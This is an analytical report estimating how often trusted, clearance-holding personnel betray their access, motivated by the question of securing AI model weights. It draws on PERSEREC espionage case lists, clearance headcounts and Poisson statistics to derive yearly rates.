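# Base rates of malicious insiders among cleared and trusted personnel

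## What a rate of betrayal measures

A malicious insider is a person who knowingly misuses authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises, such as a naval radioman who sells cipher keys or an engineer who takes source code to a competitor. Most people with such access never betray it. The base rate of malicious insiders is how often people do, usually expressed as new betrayals per person per year. Anyone deciding how many people to trust with something valuable needs some idea of this rate. AI companies face that decision over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who can reach the files can copy them. No AI company has decades of its own history to count from, so an estimate has to rely on a reference class, a group whose past record stands in for the missing one. Americans who hold a security clearance are one group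 with an unusually long public record. A clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level.

Officials began to compile that record after a scandal. In 1985 the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, a record number according to Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. One of them was John Walker, a Navy radioman who had worked with cryptographic material and had been betraying it for 20 years, in the later years with a small ring of helpers. That June the Secretary of Defense set up a commission under a retired general, Richard Stilwell. Its report, the DoD Security Review Commission's *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), said that betrayals were rare for a community the size of the defense establishment and that a "lack of firm data" had hampered the work.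 The commission asked for research, and in 1986 the Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in Monterey, California, according to PERSEREC's *History*. Its staff started a database of American spies in 1987, according to Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, and published a first full analysis in 1992. The department closed the center on October 1, 2024, but its Office of People Analytics (OPA) still offers the research for download on its *Personnel Security* page.

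A second collection covers ordinary employers as well. In 2001 CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University, began working with the US Secret Service on threats to data and critical systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes this collaboration. According to CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, the program has since 2001 gathered cases of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage in which a US court found the insider guilty. Both collections list only culprits, so they provide the numerator of a rate but not the denominator.

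### Which acts belong in the count

Official definitions of insider threat cover much more than betrayal. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA revised its guidance in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) still lists malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional actions together. This breadth suits security managers, who have to deal with the harm whatever the intent, but it makes the definitions unsuitable for calculating a base rate of malicious insiders.

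A careless insider can expose sensitive information without betraying anyone, as in CISA's example of an employee who mistypes an address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. Almost everyone mistypes an address sooner or later, so a firm that logs such slips as insider incidents can record a great many for each real theft. A compromised insider is someone whose account an outsider has taken over, for instance by luring a clerk into typing a password on a fake login page. The logs then record the outsider's actions under the clerk's name. If the same outsider collects fifty passwords this way, the count rises by fifty insiders even though none of them was disloyal.

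Counting incidents instead of people can also inflate a rate of malicious insiders. Keeney and colleagues describe an application developer who, three weeks after losing a job to downsizing, broke into the former employer's network and defaced its web pages. A month and a half later the developer got in again, reset every password and falsified 4,000 prices. One person was responsible for both incidents. A strict count might exclude the developer altogether, since the developer's own access had ended by then. CISA's definition covers anyone who "has or had" access, so a rate based on it should also include former staff in the denominator.

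Merging malicious incidents with other insider incidents can greatly overstate the rate of betrayal. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey sponsored by the security company DTEX, covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations. Negligence accounted for 53 percent, stolen credentials for 20 percent and malicious insiders for 27 percent. Counting them all as betrayals would overstate the rate nearly fourfold, and the way the survey chose its organizations could also skew the rate.

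CISA ties intentional insider threats to personal benefit or a personal grievance, which would leave out a person who spies out of loyalty to another country. Knowing misuse is the better test of malice because it does not require judging a motive.

Sources also differ in how they classify deliberate acts. Herbig's 2017 study defines classic espionage as passing controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. A leak sends such material to the press or the public, as Edward Snowden did with documents from the National Security Agency. Herbig counts leaks as espionage because the authorities increasingly do, so a total from that study includes both. In theft for a new employer, the insider takes designs, code or customer lists to the next job. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, puts this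 kind of theft in the same category as the theft of defense secrets, so a count of "theft" under that system would include spies.

Fraud is the misuse of an organization's data or systems for personal gain, as in embezzlement or insider trading. Sabotage is destruction by an insider who intends to harm the organization or someone in it. In one case from Keeney and colleagues, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired the administrator for abusive treatment of coworkers, a logic bomb (hidden code that waits for a trigger) deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

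People always notice when a production system is deleted. A leak usually appears in print, even if the leaker stays unknown. Successful espionage leaves the victim with no sign of loss, because the original document is still in the safe. A single rate for all insiders would average over very different chances of discovery, and a rate for one kind of betrayal is a poor estimate of the rate for another.

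### From a list of cases to a rate

The yearly rate of betrayal is the number of new betrayals divided by the person-years of access in which they could have happened. A person-year, a term from epidemiology, here means one person holding access for one year, so ten people with access for six months each contribute a total of five. The teaching site HealthKnowledge uses the same method to calculate a rate of illness among five people in a five-year study. Because some of them fell ill or dropped out, they contributed 18 person-years at risk rather than 25. Three became ill, so the rate is 3/18, or 0.167 per person-year.

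A yearly rate can make the chance of betrayal over a career look smaller than it is. At 1 in 50,000 a year, a person who holds access for 30 years has a roughly 1 in 1,700 chance of turning at some point. Epidemiologists call the 30-year figure a risk, and Rothman (2002) distinguishes it from the rate in a textbook chapter on measuring disease.

Prevalence is the share of people engaged in betrayal at a given moment, so it depends on how long each betrayal lasts. When betrayals are rare and the rate is steady, prevalence is roughly the yearly rate times the average duration. A rate of 1 in 50,000 and an average of five years give a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Walker would have appeared in twenty successive yearly snapshots while adding one new case to the rate. An insider who copies a set of files over a weekend would probably appear in none. Prevalence is the right figure for estimating the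 chance that there is a spy in the building today, and the yearly rate is the right figure for estimating how many thefts to expect over the next decade.

Neither can come straight from the record, because some betrayals never reach it. The detection fraction is the share of all betrayals that investigators ever discover and that somebody then counts. With it, the whole estimate fits on one line:

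true yearly rate = known cases / (detection fraction × person-years)

A hypothetical organization with 20,000 staff, all with access, accumulates 200,000 person-years over 10 years. It knows of two malicious insiders in that time, so its known rate, which counts only discovered and published cases, is 1 in 100,000 a year. If half of all betrayals come to light, there were really four, and the true rate is 1 in 50,000 a year. The organization should then expect a new betrayal about every two and a half years. If only a tenth come to light, the same two cases imply twenty betrayals and a true rate of 1 in 10,000 a year.

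The detection fraction is the weakest of the three inputs, because no one can list the cases that nobody found. Records can supply the other two, at least in principle. Even a discovered case may not be counted. Keeney and colleagues give reasons why companies keep quiet: too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence to win one, and fear of bad publicity. They also describe a city employee who lost a promotion to finance director and deleted files the day before the new director started. Investigators identified the employee, but the city accepted a resignation and nobody filed charges. A collection that admits only convictions, as CERT describes its own, would miss that case.

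The numerator and denominator must also cover the same people over the same years. Herbig's 2017 study includes offenders who held no clearance when they began, so dividing its total by the number of clearance holders would overstate the rate among the cleared. An analyst could date Walker's case to the 1960s, when it began, or to 1985, when he was arrested. A rate of new betrayals should date cases by when they began, but this undercounts betrayals in recent years because some of the people who turned then are still undiscovered.

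### What a handful of cases can show

Two known cases is a small count, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If betrayals happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a fixed amount of exposure follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ, the chance of exactly *k* cases is e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!. An organization that should expect two known cases per decade will see none in about one decade out of seven, and four or more about equally often. Its security chief could be rewarded or fired because of this chance variation, even if nothing about the staff had changed.

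The same reasoning in reverse gives a confidence interval, the range of expected counts that fit what the organization observed. For two cases, the lower 95 percent limit is the expected count at which two or more cases would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the expected count at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The table in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives these limits as 0.24 and 7.22. The State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* prints the same limits as multipliers for turning small numbers of deaths into rates. For the invented organization's 200,000 person-years, the limits work out as follows.

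| Known cases | 95% limits on the expected count | Range for the known yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | zero to 1 in 54,000 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 1 in 7.9 million to 1 in 36,000 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 1 in 830,000 to 1 in 28,000 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 17,000 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 11,000 |

With two cases, the top of the range is thirty times the bottom, and with ten it is still almost four times. Few single employers will ever have 20 known spies, and 20 is the minimum number of deaths the CDC, the US federal public health agency, requires before it presents a death rate. The CDC admits that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

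The interval accounts only for chance and assumes the detection fraction is known. For the invented organization, if half of betrayals are detected, the true rate lies between about 1 in 410,000 and 1 in 14,000. If the detection fraction is known only to be between 10 and 90 percent, the limits widen to about 1 in 740,000 and 1 in 2,800, so the highest rate is more than 250 times the lowest. More person-years of data reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty about how many betrayals stay hidden.

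The estimate also assumes that cases are independent, but spies sometimes recruit each other. The four men whose arrests led to the Stilwell commission, three retired from the Navy and one still serving, were part of one conspiracy. Counting them as four independent events makes the evidence look firmer than it is. An analyst can avoid this problem by counting rings instead of people, but the resulting rate measures how often betrayals start rather than how many people take part.

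Many organizations have no known case, but they can still estimate an upper bound on the rate. The chance of seeing zero cases is e^(−λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ reaches 3.00. So if nothing has happened in *T* person-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The table's 3.69 for zero cases is higher because it leaves 2.5 percent, not 5, beyond the upper limit.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Their results still left a maximum risk of three divided by the number of patients.

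Suppose a firm has given 500 people access to something valuable for four years and knows of no betrayal. With 2,000 person-years and no known case, the upper bound on its annual rate of betrayal is 3 in 2,000, or about 1 in 670. If the firm would notice only half of all betrayals, the bound is about 1 in 330. A firm whose true rate was 1 in 50,000 would have had a 96 percent chance of the same clean record, so it would have learned almost nothing from that record. Lowering the bound to 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 person-years without a known case, which is 300 years for 500 people, or 600 if the firm notices only half of betrayals.

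## The recorded cases of espionage by Americans

The US government has cleared millions of people since the 1940s, so its workforce is a far larger sample for estimating the rate of espionage than any single firm could offer. The cases for that estimate come from PERSEREC's list of spies, which had 209 names by 2017. Only 138 of those people definitely held a clearance when they began spying.

### How a person gets onto the list

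*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was the first published version of the list, compiled from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other researchers' case summaries. Wood and Wiskoff considered more than 150 Americans and kept 117. They left out people caught with classified papers unless there was clear evidence that the person had attempted, or at least intended, to commit espionage. The next edition, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), kept this rule. The rule requires the compilers to judge intent largely from press reports, and they concede that offenders may not know their own intentions.

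The list has never required a conviction for espionage. In the 2002 edition, 114 of the 150 people had been convicted of espionage, or of conspiring or attempting to commit it, or had admitted that they intended to spy. Another 4 killed themselves before their trial or sentencing was over. A further 14 were never prosecuted, although the compilers considered the evidence clear. Some of these had defected or died, and others had accepted immunity, retirement or a military discharge. Prosecutors initially charged the remaining 18 with espionage but ended up pursuing other offenses, often as part of a plea bargain. Counting only the first group would remove 36 people, nearly a quarter of the total.

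By 2017 Herbig was using a fifth criterion, which covers people charged with acting as unregistered agents of a foreign power if there is evidence that they collected information and passed it on, or meant to. The espionage statutes require stricter proof of what a defendant knew and intended, which may explain why prosecutors have turned to the foreign-agent charge. Since 2001 they have brought that charge against twice as many people as in any earlier decade.

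Including people who were never convicted makes sense for a base rate, because a spy who escapes to Moscow a day before the arrest has betrayed the same trust as one who stands trial. But it also means that a few people on the list may be innocent. Katrina Leung, who is on the list, went free because of misconduct by the prosecution.

The list also mixes completed betrayals with failed attempts. Of the 150 people in the 2002 edition, 39 never passed anything because the authorities intercepted them first. Some had only ever dealt with undercover agents. Robert Hoffman, a Navy cryptologic technician who had retired the year before, left three batches of secret naval information in a hollow tree in Virginia for FBI agents he took to be Russians. He might not have found a real buyer without the FBI's invitation. Failed attempts like his belong in a count of people willing to betray, but not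 in a count of actual losses.

Everything on the list comes from open sources. The compilers checked some missing details in classified investigative files but stored only unclassified information, apart from some marked for official use. Herbig and Wiskoff say that government records contain more cases than the public ones. The list therefore omits some spies whom the government has caught, as well as any it has not. Outsiders cannot recheck the coding because the database is for official use only, but they can consult the published tables and the names in Herbig's appendix.

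### Why old decades keep gaining cases

The total rose from 117 in 1992 to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017. The later editions do not include every case from the earlier ones. Wood and Wiskoff started in 1945. Herbig and Wiskoff moved the wartime spies into a separate database and started in 1947, but made an exception for Norman Rees, who passed oil-industry information to the Soviets from 1942 into the 1970s.

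Since 2008 the reports have grouped people by the year they began to spy, not the year of arrest, so the count for a past decade can still change. The number who began in the 1980s rose from 64 in the 2002 edition to 74 in the 2017 edition. Most of the increase comes from nine people listed in Herbig's appendix with arrest dates of September 2001 or later. One of them is Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983 while she was a graduate student. She later worked for several federal agencies. In 2002 she moved to Sweden, from where she could not be extradited, and the government did not unseal her indictment until 2013.

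Some of the growth probably comes from the wider criteria as well as from late discovery. Between the same two editions, the number of people recorded as beginning espionage in the 1990s rose from 20 to 28. Eight of the 28 had no clearance and passed unclassified information to Cuba, North Korea or Iraq.

The appendix lists 32 people who began spying between 2000 and 2009 and only 7 who began in 2010 or later. The last cohort nominally runs to 2015, but nobody in it started after 2013. This drop need not mean that espionage collapsed, because Herbig's project ended in March 2017 and its data omit anyone still undiscovered by then. The count for the 1980s once looked low for the same reason.

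### What prosecutors chose to make public

Open-source lists include only spies whose cases became public, and for much of the Cold War the agencies preferred to keep cases secret. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a secret 1954 agreement between the CIA and the Justice Department that let the CIA alone decide whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime, including espionage, for investigation. The agencies feared that a trial would expose secrets and invite retaliation against American agents abroad, so they often preferred to identify a spy and quietly cut off the spy's access. The database has only 11 prosecuted cases from 1966 to 1975, nine of them in military courts.

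President Ford ended the agreement in February 1976, and President Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, set out to show that the government could try spies without exposing the secrets involved. An early test was the case of William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee who resigned after a poor evaluation and took a Top Secret manual for the KH-11 reconnaissance satellite with him. He sold it to a Soviet officer in Greece for $3,000. Neither the CIA nor the Defense Department wanted a trial, but Bell's department prosecuted him, with closed hearings on the most sensitive points.

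Congress then passed two laws that made such trials easier. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court to approve wiretaps and similar surveillance. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 let judges review secret evidence in private and have a summary presented in court instead of the full text. This weakened "greymail", a defendant's threat to reveal secrets in open court unless prosecutors offered a deal. The authorities arrested 62 Americans for espionage-related crimes in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of that decade's threefold increase in public cases to the new laws and the change in policy.

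Those changes make the earliest cohort the least complete, especially for the CIA. An unknown number of spies inside the agency resigned or retired without any reporter hearing of them. The count for the 1980s is closer to the number of spies the government caught, so some of the apparent increase between the two periods comes from a change in record keeping.

### Who held a clearance

Herbig records the clearance each person held when the espionage began. Adding up the levels gives these totals. The classic espionage column includes people whose cases also fell under another heading.

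| Began spying | People | Cleared | Not cleared | Unknown | Classic espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 64 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 70 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 52 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 | 186 |

Of the 138 cleared people, 95 held a Top Secret clearance, 39 a Secret clearance and 4 a Confidential one. Of the 95, 35 also had access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence material with extra restrictions. Although most of the 138 held a Top Secret clearance, that alone does not show that people with high clearances are more likely to commit espionage, because the rate also depends on how many people hold each level.

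Dividing all 209 people by the number of clearance holders would overstate the known rate by about half. For the latest cohort the error would be about 80 percent, because the share of people without clearances has grown from 18 percent in the first cohort to 43 percent. Comparing the full totals would also hide part of the decline among cleared people. About 1.5 cleared people a year began spying between 1947 and 1979, 5 a year in the 1980s, and about 1.5 a year between 1990 and 2013.

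It is not always clear whether someone held a clearance "at the start". Velazquez agreed to work for Cuba six years before the first government job that Herbig describes, yet is not among the 62 people without a clearance, and so must count as cleared or unknown. Glenn Shriver, a college graduate whom Chinese intelligence paid $70,000 to apply to the State Department and the CIA, is among the 62. In both cases, a foreign service hoped to plant the recruit in the government. A few such inconsistencies would hardly change the total of 138 cleared people, and counting all nine unknowns as cleared would raise it only to 147.

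### How people without a clearance took part

The largest group of uncleared offenders, 22 of the 62, worked with someone who had or once had access. Gwendolyn Myers, who worked at a Washington bank, spent decades helping her husband, a State Department analyst, spy for Cuba. She typed up what he had memorized or noted at work, and passed papers to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. Nathaniel Nicholson carried messages to Russian officers from his father, a former CIA officer already in prison for espionage. In such cases the cleared partner usually has a separate entry. Adding the spouse or son to the numerator would count one breach of a clearance twice, and would include people the denominator leaves out because they were not cleared.

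Another 21 people passed unclassified material. Sixteen of them passed ordinary unclassified information. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, sent North Korea publicly available material on American intentions and received at least $18,000. The other five dealt in goods or technical data that export laws restrict. Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military hardware, offered an undercover agent a fighter jet for $3.25 million, on the understanding that it would go to Iran. Offenders in the latest cohort include a truck driver, a Taekwondo instructor and a clerk in a pizza parlor. Some of these people did real harm, but the government had never trusted them with secrets, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often trusted people betray that trust.

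Twelve of the uncleared are harder to leave out of a count of insiders, because they had once had access. Ten relied on memory, as Hoffman did after leaving the Navy. Two kept documents to sell later. One of these was Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory who worked on the network that controls military satellites. Orr lost access in 2011, retired, and took training materials and sensitive technical data with him. Herbig dates the espionage to 2013, when he began dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a representative of China, and so classes him as uncleared. But the theft itself happened about two years earlier, around the time his access ended.

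A rate among people who currently hold access should exclude the ten of these twelve who sold what they remembered, but should arguably include the two hoarders. An organization that wants to know what share of the people it has ever trusted will betray it should count all twelve and include former staff in the denominator. Adding all twelve brings the numerator to 150.

Of the remaining seven people, two falsely claimed to have secrets, and five stole classified material without holding a clearance. One of the five was Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. His duties included tearing up classified pages for the dumpster, but he took a pile of them home and offered them to the Soviets. Jeffries was plainly an insider, with authorized access to the premises and the pages, and a company calculating a rate for its own staff would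 have to count him. He is excluded from a rate for clearance holders only because his employer had ignored the rules.

### A wider meaning of espionage

For most of the Cold War, classic espionage was the only kind that prosecutors pursued in any number. Herbig now distinguishes four more: leaks, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, export violations, and economic espionage. Unregistered agents act secretly for another government, whether or not any secrets are involved. Export violations send controlled technology abroad. Economic espionage, a federal crime since 1996, is the theft of trade secrets that benefits a foreign government. One person can fall into two categories.

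Classic espionage made up 94 percent of cases in the first cohort, 95 percent in the second and 78 percent in the third. These shares reflect both what people do and what the authorities choose to prosecute. Prosecutors have applied old export and registration laws to conduct they once treated differently or ignored. Officials leaked to reporters for decades with little risk until the Obama administration brought roughly a dozen leak prosecutions, more than all its predecessors since 1945 combined. The 2008 edition concluded that the espionage laws needed revision, partly because cases involving stateless groups strained them, according to Secrecy News, which obtained a copy.

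Restricting the numerator to clearance holders removes most of the wider definition's effect on comparisons between periods. Of the 186 people Herbig lists as having committed classic espionage, 134 held a clearance when they began. The full list has 138 cleared people, so only 4 of the 23 non-classic offenders were cleared.

Leaks need separate treatment because Herbig also codes all seven leakers as classic spies. One of them, the former CIA officer John Kiriakou, counts as uncleared because he relied on his memory. Removing the others would reduce the 134 by at most six, leaving about 128 who held a clearance and dealt with a foreign power, or tried to. Herbig discusses Snowden but leaves him out of the total because there had been no trial, which seems inconsistent with the criterion that admits defectors. Adding him would hardly change the rate, but his case could account for more lost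 material than dozens of others.

Herbig codes only one of the 209 people under economic espionage, and codes that person under a foreign-agent offense as well. The list consists mainly of people who betrayed the government, plus a few export dealers and foreign agents, so it cannot be used to estimate how often engineers take trade secrets from private companies.

### Cases since 2015

The PERSEREC series of espionage reports has no edition after 2017. A later study from the center, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), covers a somewhat later period but counts a different group. It includes people who deliberately removed Defense Department resources from where they belonged, whatever the classification and whether or not they tried to pass them on. The study found 83 such people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, the date of the Stilwell commission's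 report, and who pleaded guilty or were convicted by the end of 2017.

All but one of the 83 were current or former service members, civilian employees or contractors of the Defense Department, so this list is much closer to a list of insiders than Herbig's. At least 53 held a clearance when they began, 17 did not, and the status of 13 is unknown. Two researchers coded each case independently, and a third settled any remaining disagreements. The study leaves out people who betrayed only the CIA, the FBI or the State Department, and its starting date excludes John Walker, whom the FBI had arrested that May.

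Subtracting one list from the other does not give a figure for recent years. Many people are on both lists, including Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, but others are on only one. Jaros and colleagues include Thomas Drake, whom they describe as leaking classified information out of opposition to domestic spying, but he is not among Herbig's 209. They also include seven people who removed material and, as far as the record shows, never tried to give it to anyone. PERSEREC's espionage criteria would exclude such people unless there was evidence that they intended to pass it on.

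The case of Harold Martin, a government contractor arrested in August 2016, shows how much the difference between the espionage and exfiltration criteria could matter in a newer count. The authorities accused him of taking 50 terabytes of data over two decades and keeping it in a house, a car and a shed. He meets the espionage criteria only if there is clear evidence that he intended to pass the material on. A conviction for removing it is enough under the exfiltration criteria, though his would have come too late for the 2019 study. An employer worried about copies of its most valuable files leaving the building would surely want to count someone like him.

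PERSEREC closed in 2024. According to OPA, many products of the Threat Lab, which PERSEREC founded in 2018 to apply social science to insider threats, are now with the Center for Development of Security Excellence. Someone else would have to extend the espionage list to 2026 by going through the Justice Department's announcements case by case. They would have to decide how to treat hoarders like Martin, defendants still awaiting trial, and foreign agents who never held a clearance. Some of the people arrested since 2015 would also belong in earlier cohorts, because they began spying long before their arrest.

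Without such a count, the older pace gives a rough estimate. If cleared people kept entering the record at about 1.5 a year, the eleven years from 2016 to 2026 would add about 17 to the 138. Chance alone could put the true addition anywhere between about 9 and 26, and the range would be wider if prosecutors had become more or less willing to bring cases. Because these 17 are a projection, they do not belong in the numerator of a known rate.

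## How many people hold clearances, and the yearly rate that follows

Calculating a rate from Herbig's 138 cleared spies requires knowing how many people held clearances when they began spying. For most of the period, nobody knew exactly. Before Congress required annual counts in 2010, the best figures came from GAO, Congress's audit agency, which mostly sent questionnaires to other agencies and added up the answers. Together, the old estimates and the newer official totals imply that, counting only known cases, roughly 1 in 2.8 million clearance holders a year has begun spying since 1990, and that the rate was nearly four times as high in the 1980s.

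### Five decades of headcounts

The Defense Department and its contractors employ most cleared people. According to GAO (1987), they had about 4.1 million in October 1984, 50 percent more than in 1975. In June 1985, the month after John Walker's arrest, the Secretary of Defense ordered a 10 percent cut because too many people held clearances without needing to see any secrets. By October 1986 the total was down to 2.7 million. If the same number of people had begun spying in both years, the rate would have appeared to rise by half because fewer people held clearances.

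Early figures for the whole government are less complete. GAO's congressional testimony *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) gives a total of 4.3 million for March 1985, excluding the CIA and the National Security Agency. Two later surveys both give 3.2 million, GAO's *Information Security* (1989) for the end of 1987 and GAO's *Personnel Security Investigations* (1994) for 1993. Neither survey covered the CIA. Herbig's list includes CIA spies, so these headcounts are slightly too small for calculating a rate from it.

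GAO estimated that 2.4 million people held clearances in 2009, not counting some intelligence agencies, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That estimate was far too low. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then made the first official count and announced 4.2 million for October 2010, a figure it revised to 4.7 million a year later, as FAS reported. An espionage rate calculated from GAO's estimate would be about twice as high as one calculated from the revised count.

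The official total peaked at 5.1 million in October 2013. *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (Aftergood 2015) reports that it fell by more than 635,000 over the next year because agencies reviewed who still needed a clearance. About three quarters of that drop were people who had no access to classified information. The total fell again in 2015, and ODNI attributed most of that decline to the Defense Department's work on its data quality, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

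ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counts people as eligible once they have passed an investigation, and as in access only after a briefing that admits them to classified information. The *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* makes the same distinction. Of the 4,243,937 people eligible in October 2019, 2,949,756 were in access. Those who are eligible but not in access include people who support the military and might need access at short notice.

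| Date | People with clearances | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | 4.1 million | Defense Department and contractors only | GAO |
| March 1985 | 4.3 million | Without CIA and National Security Agency | GAO |
| End of 1985 | 3.7 million | Without CIA | GAO |
| End of 1987 | 3.2 million | Without CIA | GAO |
| 1993 | 3.2 million | Without CIA | GAO |
| October 2010 | 4.7 million | Whole government | FAS |
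| October 2011 | 4.86 million | Whole government | FAS |
| October 2012 | 4.92 million | Whole government | FAS |
| October 2013 | 5.1 million | Whole government | Aftergood |
| October 2014 | 4.5 million | Whole government | Aftergood |
| October 2015 | 4.25 million | Whole government | FAS |
| October 2017 | 4.03 million | Whole government | *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* |
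| October 2019 | 4.24 million | Whole government | ODNI |

In August 2022, the latest report ODNI had released was still the one for 2019, according to *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a newer total of about 5.4 million for October 2022. That figure also includes people who are eligible for a sensitive position but not necessarily for classified information, so it does not show that the cleared population grew by a quarter in three years.

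The most recent figures cover only the Defense Department and leave out four of its intelligence agencies. They come from a chart in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which runs to the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. ClearanceJobs read an earlier edition of the chart as showing about 4.6 million eligible people in fiscal year 2021 and 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026. Some of these people have left their jobs and remain in the system only because their eligibility has not expired. The number who actually have access to classified information has stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million.

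### How far to trust the totals

GAO's 2025 audit gives some reason to doubt the government's clearance data. GAO examined 305 statistics, ranging from processing times to headcounts, that seven agencies were required to report to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. It found 191 of them, or 63 percent, inaccurate or incomplete. Problems were more common among the 28 headcounts, of which 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. The other four all came from the General Services Administration.

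GAO tested the headcounts by comparing two places on ODNI's form where agencies are supposed to enter the same number. Five of the seven agencies had entered different numbers. GAO expressed each mismatch as the difference between the two entries divided by their average. Nine of the 14 inaccurate headcounts were off by at least 50 percent, meaning one entry was at least 1.7 times the other. Three of those nine were off by at least 100 percent, meaning one entry was at least three times the other. The National Capital Planning Commission had sent nothing, and one of its officials told GAO that ODNI had never mentioned the requirement.

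These errors do not carry over directly to the national totals. The seven agencies were not a random sample, and a large error at a small agency barely affects a total of 4 million. ODNI also compiled its annual totals differently, by merging three databases of clearance records and removing duplicates. Still, an office that did not notice two conflicting entries on the same form may have missed other errors. GAO could not check whether the agencies' underlying records were correct.

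The revised count for 2010 is better evidence of how wrong an annual total can be, because ODNI had to raise its first figure by about 12 percent. That error is small compared with the chance variation in a few dozen spy cases.

### The known rate since 1990

The rates below are this report's own calculations from Herbig's cases and the headcounts above. They include only spies whose cases became public.

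Of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. The cleared population has to be estimated, because there is no sound count for the whole government between 1993 and 2010. If it was 3.2 million from 1990 to 1993, grew steadily to 4.7 million in 2010, and then followed the official totals, it averaged about 4 million people, which gives about 104 million person-years over the 26 years. The known rate is therefore 37 divided by 104 million, or about 1 in 2.8 million a year.

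The assumption of steady growth could be wrong. The Defense Department had only 2.4 million cleared personnel around 2000, according to GAO's *DOD Personnel*, so most of the growth may have come after the September 2001 attacks. If the total stayed at 3.2 million until 2001 and then climbed, the average would be 3.8 million and the rate about 1 in 2.7 million.

Chance matters more, since the 95 percent limits on the expected count for 37 cases are 26 and 51. The table combines those limits with three possible sizes of the cleared population.

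| Average cleared population | Person-years | Known yearly rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 78 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 3.0 million to 1 in 1.5 million |
| 4 million | 104 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4.0 million to 1 in 2.0 million |
| 5 million | 130 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 5.0 million to 1 in 2.5 million |

The lowest estimate of the rate, which uses the largest population and the fewest expected cases, is about a third of the highest, which uses the smallest population and the most cases. So the known rate is fairly well established, to within a factor of two either way.

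The rate changes modestly depending on which years and cases are counted. Nobody in this cohort began after 2013, and stopping the count of person-years at the end of 2013 raises the rate to about 1 in 2.6 million. Leaving out the six cleared leakers lowers it to about 1 in 3.4 million.

The rate also seems to have been steady within the period. Herbig lists 14 people without clearances among the 28 who began in the 1990s, and 15 among the 39 who began later. That leaves 14 and 24 people with clearances, if one person whose status is unknown is counted. The yearly rates are about 1 in 2.4 million for the 1990s and 1 in 2.9 million for 2000 to 2015, and chance could easily explain the difference.

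### The 1980s and before

In the 1980s, 50 cleared people began spying, or five a year. GAO's totals for that decade range from 4.3 million down to 3.2 million, and the Defense Department's numbers had been rising since 1975, so 3.7 million is a reasonable average. Over ten years that makes 37 million person-years, for a known rate of about 1 in 740,000 a year. The 95 percent range is 1 in 1.0 million to 1 in 560,000, which does not overlap the range for the later period at any of the three population sizes.

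Errors in the headcounts cannot explain a gap this large. The 1980s rate would match the later one only if about 14 million people had held clearances, more than three times GAO's highest estimate.

Conviction records give a similar figure. According to GAO, courts convicted 80 federal employees and contractors who had held clearances of espionage between 1982 and September 1999. The cleared population accumulated about 62 million person-years in that period, or about one conviction per 780,000 person-years. The cases are dated by conviction rather than by when the spying began, so many of the 1990s convictions are of people who began spying in the 1980s.

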